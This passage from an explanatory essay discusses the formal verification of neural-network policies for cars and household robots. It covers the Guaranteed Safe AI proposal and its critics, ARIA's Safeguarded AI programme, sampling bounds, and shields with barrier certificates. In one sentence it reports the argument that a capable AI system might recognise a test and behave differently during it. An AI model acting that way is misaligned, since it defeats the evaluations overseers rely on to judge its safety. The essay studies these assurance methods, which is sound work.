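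The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) adds that complete and correct specifications become harder to write as a system becomes harder to model. So for both agents, proving that they respect a few physical limits is more realistic than proving that they behave well in general.

### Can a verifier bound a large network?

Bounding methods have improved quickly, as CLIPPER's lead over its predecessor shows. These improvements help a lot if most of the time goes into analysing the network, but much less if the problem is the number of cells.

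The networks are also very large. The perception head that was easiest to verify in the braking experiments had 98,000 parameters. A policy with three billion would have about 30,000 times as many. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. He also says that proofs are irrelevant if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. This objection is too strong, because a verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds, though this makes the result less precise.

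The type of network is another problem. According to Manganaris and colleagues, many verification tools work only for shallow or moderately deep networks that have no memory and whose outputs are piecewise linear. The best robot policies increasingly use transformers, which are built around attention, and diffusion models, which produce an action by removing noise from a random starting point in several steps.

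Developers can make verification easier by separating perception from control. The verifier can then analyse a small controller thoroughly and needs only a bound on the perception network's error. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people can define safety for a whole vehicle even though nobody can formally define correct object recognition.

This is harder for the household robot. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine that it runs a vision-language model, a single large network that handles images and text, and that it learns continuously. A proof covers one fixed set of weights, so every update would require a new proof.

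### Memory as hidden state

A driving agent should remember a pedestrian who has just walked behind a van. A recurrent network does this with its hidden state, while a transformer attends to earlier observations. In both cases, the verifier also has to bound the values this memory can take.

If a hidden state has 256 numbers, halving the range of each gives 2²⁵⁶ cells, or about 10⁷⁷. As with pixels, nearly all of these cells are irrelevant, in this case because no sequence of observations leads to them. Marzari and colleagues explain that standard bounding methods can't separate hidden states that could arise from those that couldn't, so the impossible ones cause false alarms.

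Memory doesn't always add to the dimension of the problem. If the environment is deterministic and the start states differ in only two variables, those two variables determine everything the agent has seen and therefore everything it remembers. They no longer do if something random happens at every step. If a transformer takes the last 100 images as input, and each image depends on four independent latent variables, its next action depends on 400. A household robot that has to remember where it left things may need a history several hours long.

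Marzari and colleagues describe both kinds of policy as open problems. Transformers are difficult because of attention and because existing abstractions represent histories of varying length poorly.

### Can anyone trust the model of the environment?

The usual assumption of a known environment is reasonable for a car's brakes and tyres, but not for the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the policy to be safe under every behaviour in the set, so that the verifier doesn't have to predict what anyone will do.

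This can make the proof very cautious. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 1.5 m from the car's path, and the model allows them to step out at any moment, moving at up to 2 m/s. They could be in front of the car 0.75 seconds later. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in that time only if it is driving at 3.75 m/s (13.5 km/h) or less. The verifier would reject most policies that pass pedestrians at normal city speeds. A narrower set of behaviours would allow faster driving, but the proof would not cover a pedestrian who does something outside the set.

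Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask for the full guarantee only in specified driving scenarios. Monitors check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over that has to meet fewer requirements and relies on weaker assumptions. This design is sensible, but the monitors depend on the car's existing sensors, which can't detect the child behind the van.

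Homes vary more than roads and have no equivalent of lane markings or traffic rules. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the household robot's world model only briefly, as a variety of layouts and tasks plus constraints on the robot. The example shows what a guarantee would require but gives little reason to think anyone could build the model soon.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The proposal combines a world model, a mathematical safety specification and a verifier that shows how far the AI system meets the specification in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone are not enough for very capable systems, partly because a system might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

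The proposal allows many kinds of evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5. Trained black-box simulators, such as the image generators in the braking experiments, are at level 1, and models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3. The braking proofs therefore combine a strong verifier with a weak world model.

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults but had no proof that it would land safely. His main test case is self-driving cars, none of which comes with a formal guarantee that it won't crash, even though lives are at risk and companies have invested heavily.

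He also argues that even a perfect model would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Refinement can handle measurement error, since a cell covers every state within that error, but it can't account for an object the sensors missed.

Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection, that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would prefer people to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

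Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered some of this in their paper. One answer is to include the chance that the model is wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a proof for n steps still gives a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

that the real system is safe. For an agent that acts 20 times a second, an hour is 72,000 steps. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the guarantee for one hour is 93%, and with ε = 10⁻⁵ it is only 49%. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, probably by comparing the model with real data, so the final guarantee is partly statistical.

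They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who would rely on testing instead, but it doesn't make a particular model accurate. Their third reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can plan reliably in the real world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That reply seems weaker, because a system may predict the world well using a network that people can't audit and verifiers can't bound.

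Some of the disagreement is about how much the proposal promises. A commenter on Dickson's essay complained that he attacked an extreme version, in which a verifier would have to simulate whole human bodies to prove that a piece of DNA is harmless. The commenter pointed to narrower goals in the paper, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. The equivalent for a household robot would be a proof that it never exceeds a force limit, which is much more plausible than a proof that it never harms anyone.

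*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) defended the proposal against criticism from Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. In the discussion, one defender agreed that there were "not yet compelling demonstrations". According to another comment, several researchers planned to do conceptual work first and wait for AI to get better at writing code and translating mathematics into formal language.

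The largest practical attempt is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. Dalrymple led it until Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, took over. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could run safety-critical systems, including physical ones, under mathematical guarantees. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said it had cancelled its plan to fund specialised AI for this work because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities. He wanted to build broader verification tools instead, and his leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

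ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the programme later dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann also writes in the programme's updated plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely.

The stated reasons for these changes were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so the changes don't show that the approach failed. The first round of physical projects continues, and Ammann lists robots that work around people among possible later applications. But the programme has moved away from the claim that critics doubted most, which is that strong guarantees are possible in an open physical environment.

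It now relies heavily on proofs written by AI. An AI system writes code together with a proof, and a small trusted program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. Dickson had doubted that AI would do much to improve formal models before becoming dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of verified software but doubts that it can replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. For an agent that acts on images, machine-written proofs could make the verifier much stronger, but they can't show that the images in the model look like what the agent will see in the real world.

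### What sampling offers instead

A tester can avoid most of these difficulties by running the agent many times and counting failures. Suppose it fails with probability ε or more per run. The chance of seeing no failure in N independent runs is then at most

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ e^(−εN).

This is no larger than β if

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ε.

So after N runs without a failure, the tester can say with confidence 1 − β that the failure rate is below ε. For β = 10⁻⁶, the numbers are:

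| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed without a failure | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 13,816 | 10 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 million | 26 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 13.8 billion | 26,000 years |

The formula doesn't depend on the number of state variables or on the size or type of the network, so the same 13,816 runs are enough for a pole on a cart and for a household robot controlled by a transformer. Raising the confidence by lowering β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² only doubles the number of runs. Verifying a very low failure rate takes many more runs, although a tester can run many simulations in parallel.

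The guarantee holds only for the distribution that the runs came from. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without needing help from its test driver. One might conclude that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles. If each mile counts as an independent run, the formula gives only 63% confidence in that conclusion, and 95% confidence would take about three million miles. Even then, the conclusion could become false if human drivers got used to autonomous cars and began to drive more aggressively around them.

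An agent with a low average failure rate can also have a dangerous region of start states. If it always crashes from one in 100,000 start states, its failure rate is only 0.00001, and 13,816 runs will probably include none of those states. A proof over cells covers every start state. If an opponent can choose the start state, the average is a poor measure of the risk.

### Enumerating the unsafe regions

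Several methods combine sampling with bounds. Some of them search for all the inputs for which a policy would choose a forbidden action. The verifier repeatedly splits the input space and keeps the pieces in which the policy is unsafe. Probabilistic versions use samples to check whether each piece is unsafe, which is faster but allows a small error.

Marzari and colleagues compare PREMAP, which uses linear bounds on the network, with two probabilistic methods, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe. The table shows the share of the unsafe region that each found and the time it took:

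| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 90.8%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 75.5%, 32 s | 76.5%, 2 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | 75.1%, 85 s | 76.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 59 s |
| Aircraft joining a formation | 78.7%, 656 s | 85.0%, 260 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

PREMAP had 0% error on every task, and the probabilistic methods had errors between 0.02% and 0.5%. On the collision-avoidance task, an exact method found the whole region but took 6,352 seconds (about 1.75 hours), so accepting a small error saved much time.

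However, all the faster methods missed between 9% and 25% of the unsafe region, so they can't show that a policy is safe. They are more useful for finding where a developer could retrain the policy or add a safeguard. The tests also covered only single decisions by fairly small networks that take a list of numbers as input.

### Searching where the model is uncertain

Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, start with an abstraction learned from recorded runs. They group similar states into clusters, estimate the transition probabilities between them and check the result with the model checker Storm. If Storm finds no violation, their method searches for one in simulation:

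1. It starts from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk.
2. It uses five networks trained on the recorded data to judge whether a state is familiar. If they disagree strongly, the data probably contain few similar states.
3. If a state is too familiar, it changes the state to make it less so, then continues the run.
4. It reports a violation when a learned estimate of future danger exceeds a threshold.

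The tests covered two navigation tasks and insulin dosing for a simulated patient with diabetes. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. The guided search, with a budget of 100 runs, found 94 in a maze and 86 in the other navigation task. A rival search method found 100 in the insulin task, but those violations were much closer to situations already in the data.

These counts are weak evidence of how often the policies fail, because the search is designed to start in risky places. They also depend on the learned danger estimate, and the search may alter a state into one the agent would never reach. A developer would have to replay each case to confirm it.

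Le and colleagues prove that the method misses a violation with only a small probability, but their proof relies on very strong assumptions. One is that every unsafe run either appears in the abstraction or starts in a cluster that the abstraction marks as risky, which is close to what a verifier would need to prove. In the insulin task, the abstraction matched the policy's action in only 37% of clusters.

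Another of their experiments shows the danger of trusting a learned abstraction. With a safeguard that switches to a more cautious policy when the estimated risk is high, Storm found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still found 63 in the maze and 57 in the other task. The method doesn't yet work with images.

### Verifying something smaller than the policy

A safeguard like this, called a shield, checks the policy's actions and replaces those it classifies as dangerous. If the shield is simple enough, a verifier can prove that the combined system is safe without analysing the policy.

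The braking car shows how this works. It can brake at 5 m/s², so at a distance d from an obstacle and a speed v, its spare distance is

B = d − v²/10.

The shield predicts the next state and allows any action that keeps B at zero or above. Otherwise it brakes fully, which leaves B unchanged until the car stops. A car that starts with B ≥ 0 therefore never hits the obstacle. For example, when the car is 30 m from the obstacle and moving at 14 m/s, B is 10.4 m. If the policy selects coasting for the next second, the car would reach 16 m at the same speed, with B = −3.6 m. The shield brakes instead, and after a second the car is at 18.5 m and 9 m/s, where B is still 10.4 m.

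The function B is a barrier certificate, which means it is non-negative at every start state and negative at every unsafe state, and its value can't go from non-negative to negative in one step. A verifier only has to check single steps, so errors don't build up over a long horizon. For a car without a shield, though, the check has to include the policy network.

Finding a suitable function by hand is often hard. Ammann plans to train neural networks as certificates, because checking a certificate can take much less computation than finding one. But Marzari and colleagues point out that learned certificates still have to be verified. The verifier must check the condition over the whole relevant state space, which may mean splitting it into cells.

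Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, build approximate certificates from sampled runs instead. They tested policies that take pixels as input on a simulated four-legged robot and a pole on a cart. With 1,000 runs, they estimated that the probability of breaking the safety rules was between 0.21 and 0.48 for the pole. Further training on states whose safety was in doubt lowered that range to 0.10–0.15. For the robot, the range fell from 0.11–0.41 to 0.09–0.18. The method needs no equations of motion, but like ordinary sampling, it assumes that the test runs resemble real use. The final upper bounds are still far too high for a safety-critical system.

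For agents that act on camera images, the main weakness of a shield is that it needs the state as input. In the car example, if the distance reading can be up to 2 m too high, the shield has to subtract 2 m before it calculates B. A radar might come with a reliable error limit, but if the shield gets its distance from the camera, someone has to prove an error limit for the perception network, which again means verifying a network that takes images as input.

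A shield also needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually brake, though stopping suddenly on a motorway can be dangerous. A household robot can stop its arm before it hits someone, but stopping doesn't help if the robot is supporting a person who is about to fall.
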